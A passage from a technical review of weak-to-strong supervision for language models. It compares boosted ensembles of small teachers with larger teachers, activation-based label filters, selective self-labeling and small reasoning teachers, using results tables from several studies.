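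Neither theory covers boosting, and Ruben and colleagues leave ensembles of specialized members to future work. Boosted teachers learn from different weightings of the data, which can in principle reduce bias as well as variance, as in the AdaBoost example where three imperfect teachers together got every training example right. But the boosted teachers in the experiments show little of this benefit. Adding a second 1B Pythia teacher raised the labeler's QuaRTz accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, while one 1.4B model scored 69.6%.

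Groups of small models can do well when the models are diverse. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which several small language models voted on the quality of another model's answers and did better than a single large judge. That panel combined diverse models, which the published boosting experiments did not do.

### When there is no larger trusted teacher

A defender of boosting could object that people won't have a larger teacher. The weak teacher stands for the most capable supervisor that people trust, and if they trusted a larger model, they would use it. On this view, comparing four 410M teachers with a 1.4B teacher isn't relevant.

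This is a good argument against treating the equal-compute results as decisive. It also changes the baseline for boosting. If the 1.4B Pythia model is the largest trusted teacher, the boosted ensemble should be compared with a single copy of that model. Adding a second boosted copy improved the 2.8B student by 1.0 points on the random split of QuaRTz and 0.6 on the easy-hard split, both within one standard error. Students gained more with 3B Qwen teachers, but the doubts about those results remain.

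The argument also assumes that people can't build a larger teacher from a small trusted one. *Trust Functions* tests one way to do this on chess puzzles. A small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches an even larger one. At each step a filter, described below, removes labels that are probably wrong. The chain started from Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and ended with Qwen3-14B.

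| How the 14B student learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the 0.6B teacher, no filter | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly from the 0.6B teacher, with the filter | 44.1% |
| Directly from an 8B teacher, with the filter | 46.1% |
| Through the chain, with the filter | 48.2% |
| From true labels | 40.0% |

With the filter, the intermediate teachers added 4.1 points to what the 0.6B model could teach directly, compared with 1.0 without it. The small starting model therefore did not set a fixed limit on how good the final teacher could be, at least on a task with plenty of data. However, training the filters relied on a large supply of puzzles with known answers, which people would not have for questions beyond their ability.

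The larger models in the chain solved more puzzles, but puzzle accuracy doesn't show that they would behave like the first, trusted model on questions nobody can check. A group worried about hidden flaws in larger models might still prefer several copies of a small model it understands well. Boosting is useful in that case, although the copies share any flaw in the original.

If the teachers are people, the relevant budget is hours of expert time, not compute. There is also no larger version of a human expert to use instead of a panel. Experiments with copies of one small model provide little evidence about whether a panel of specialists would beat one specialist with more time.

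### Filtering one teacher's labels

A group that can't or won't use a larger teacher can still use its compute to get more from the labels it has, for example by filtering them. In *Trust Functions*, the filter is a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activations at the last token of an answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. It is trained on questions with known answers. The student then trains only on the new labels with the highest estimates.

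The filter adds little compute because the teacher already produces those activations while it writes the labels. The main addition is running the teacher on the questions with known answers. In the compute budget above, if there were as many of these as questions to label, filtering would add about 1.4 units to the 1.4B teacher's 22.4. A second teacher of the same size would double the total.

The paper also tests a two-teacher method, which keeps only the examples on which two independent teachers agree. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Within each row, every method used the same number of training examples.

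| Teacher → student | Random labels | Two teachers agree | Filter on one teacher | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 69.3 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 4B | 78.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The filter beat the two-teacher method for all eight students, by 2.2 points on average, with about half the teacher compute. For the three largest Qwen students, keeping the examples on which two teachers agreed was worse than choosing labels at random. Agreement may favor questions too easy to teach the student much. These results are a reason to be wary of relying on agreement among small models, though they don't test boosting, because the two teachers were trained separately and never voted.

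The filter for these tests learned from one multiple-choice benchmark and worked on others, but it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Some of its benefit also comes from choosing which questions the student trains on. In the chess tests, a 14B student scored 44.1% with the filtered labels and 43.6% with true labels on the same puzzles, compared with 39.9% with true labels on a different selection.

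Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student decide when it needs the teacher. They used the following steps.

1. Have the student, a 14B Qwen model, answer questions from another dataset with known answers.
2. Train it to predict which of these questions it answered correctly.
3. On the new questions, use the student's own answer as the label when it gives itself more than an 80% chance of being right.
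4. Otherwise use the teacher's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

Lang and colleagues ran the method with two teachers, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B, on the yes/no versions of SciQ, BoolQ (questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). Their results let us compare the gain from selecting labels with the gain from a larger teacher. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

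| Dataset | GPT-2, all labels | GPT-2, selective | Qwen-1.8B, all labels | Qwen-1.8B, selective | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 77.9 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 65.9 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 72.0 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Selecting labels raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the larger teacher raised it by 9.4 to 15.0. The two gains partly add up, so a group can use both. The larger teacher, a Qwen model, is also newer, and it has about 15 times the parameters of the GPT-2 teacher if Lang and colleagues used GPT-2-small. Fifteen copies of GPT-2-small would take about as much compute as the Qwen teacher. Sang and colleagues tried 17 bagged copies, which did not improve their largest student.

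The selective method takes a lot of compute because step 2 trains the 14B student on an additional dataset. Training the student on each example uses as much compute as training about 110 copies of GPT-2-small on it. The method also trains the student partly on its own answers, which is a problem if weak supervision is meant to keep a model that people don't yet trust under their control.

### Teachers that show their reasoning

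A teacher can also provide a worked solution instead of just an answer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen2.5 models write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned students of 7 to 32 billion parameters on them. Only some of the teachers had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

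The teacher's type of training mattered more than its size. A 7B student scored 71.2% on the MATH benchmark after learning from a 1.5B teacher trained with reinforcement learning, and 67.2% after learning from a 32B teacher trained without it. On its own, the student scored 60.2%, and the 1.5B teacher scored 59.0%. On a set of 40 competition problems, the 32B teacher scored 42.5% and the 1.5B teacher 27.5%. But the student scored 40.0% after learning from the 32B teacher and 52.5% after learning from the 1.5B teacher, a difference of only five problems.

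This is the clearest case in which a small teacher beats a much larger one, and it needs no ensemble. Returns to size were also low among the teachers that had learned to reason. For a 32B student on MATH, going from a 1.5B to a 7B teacher improved performance by 11.4%, but going from 7B to 32B added only 0.4%. A teacher can still be too small, as solutions from a 0.5B teacher lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%.

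Wrong solutions also helped the 7B student. Its average across five benchmarks was 30.7% before training, 43.8% after learning only from solutions with wrong final answers, and 50.8% after learning only from those with correct ones. The wrong solutions probably taught the student to work through problems at length, which it then did more accurately than its teacher. If so, boosting addresses only part of what such a student gains, because it aims to reduce the teacher's errors.

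Yuan and colleagues report that training the 7B student on correct solutions took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning and gave slightly better results. But choosing the correct solutions requires true answers, and the comparison doesn't seem to include the time spent on the teacher's own reinforcement learning, which another group had already done.

Reasoning also increases the compute that ensembles need. If a question has 100 tokens and its answer 10, a 1,000-token solution multiplies the compute for labeling by ten. In a token-level ensemble, this increase applies to every member, and all members must wait for each token before continuing. Voting only on the final answers of separately written solutions would avoid the wait and might help identify correct solutions when true answers are missing. Yuan and colleagues leave combining several weak teachers to future work.
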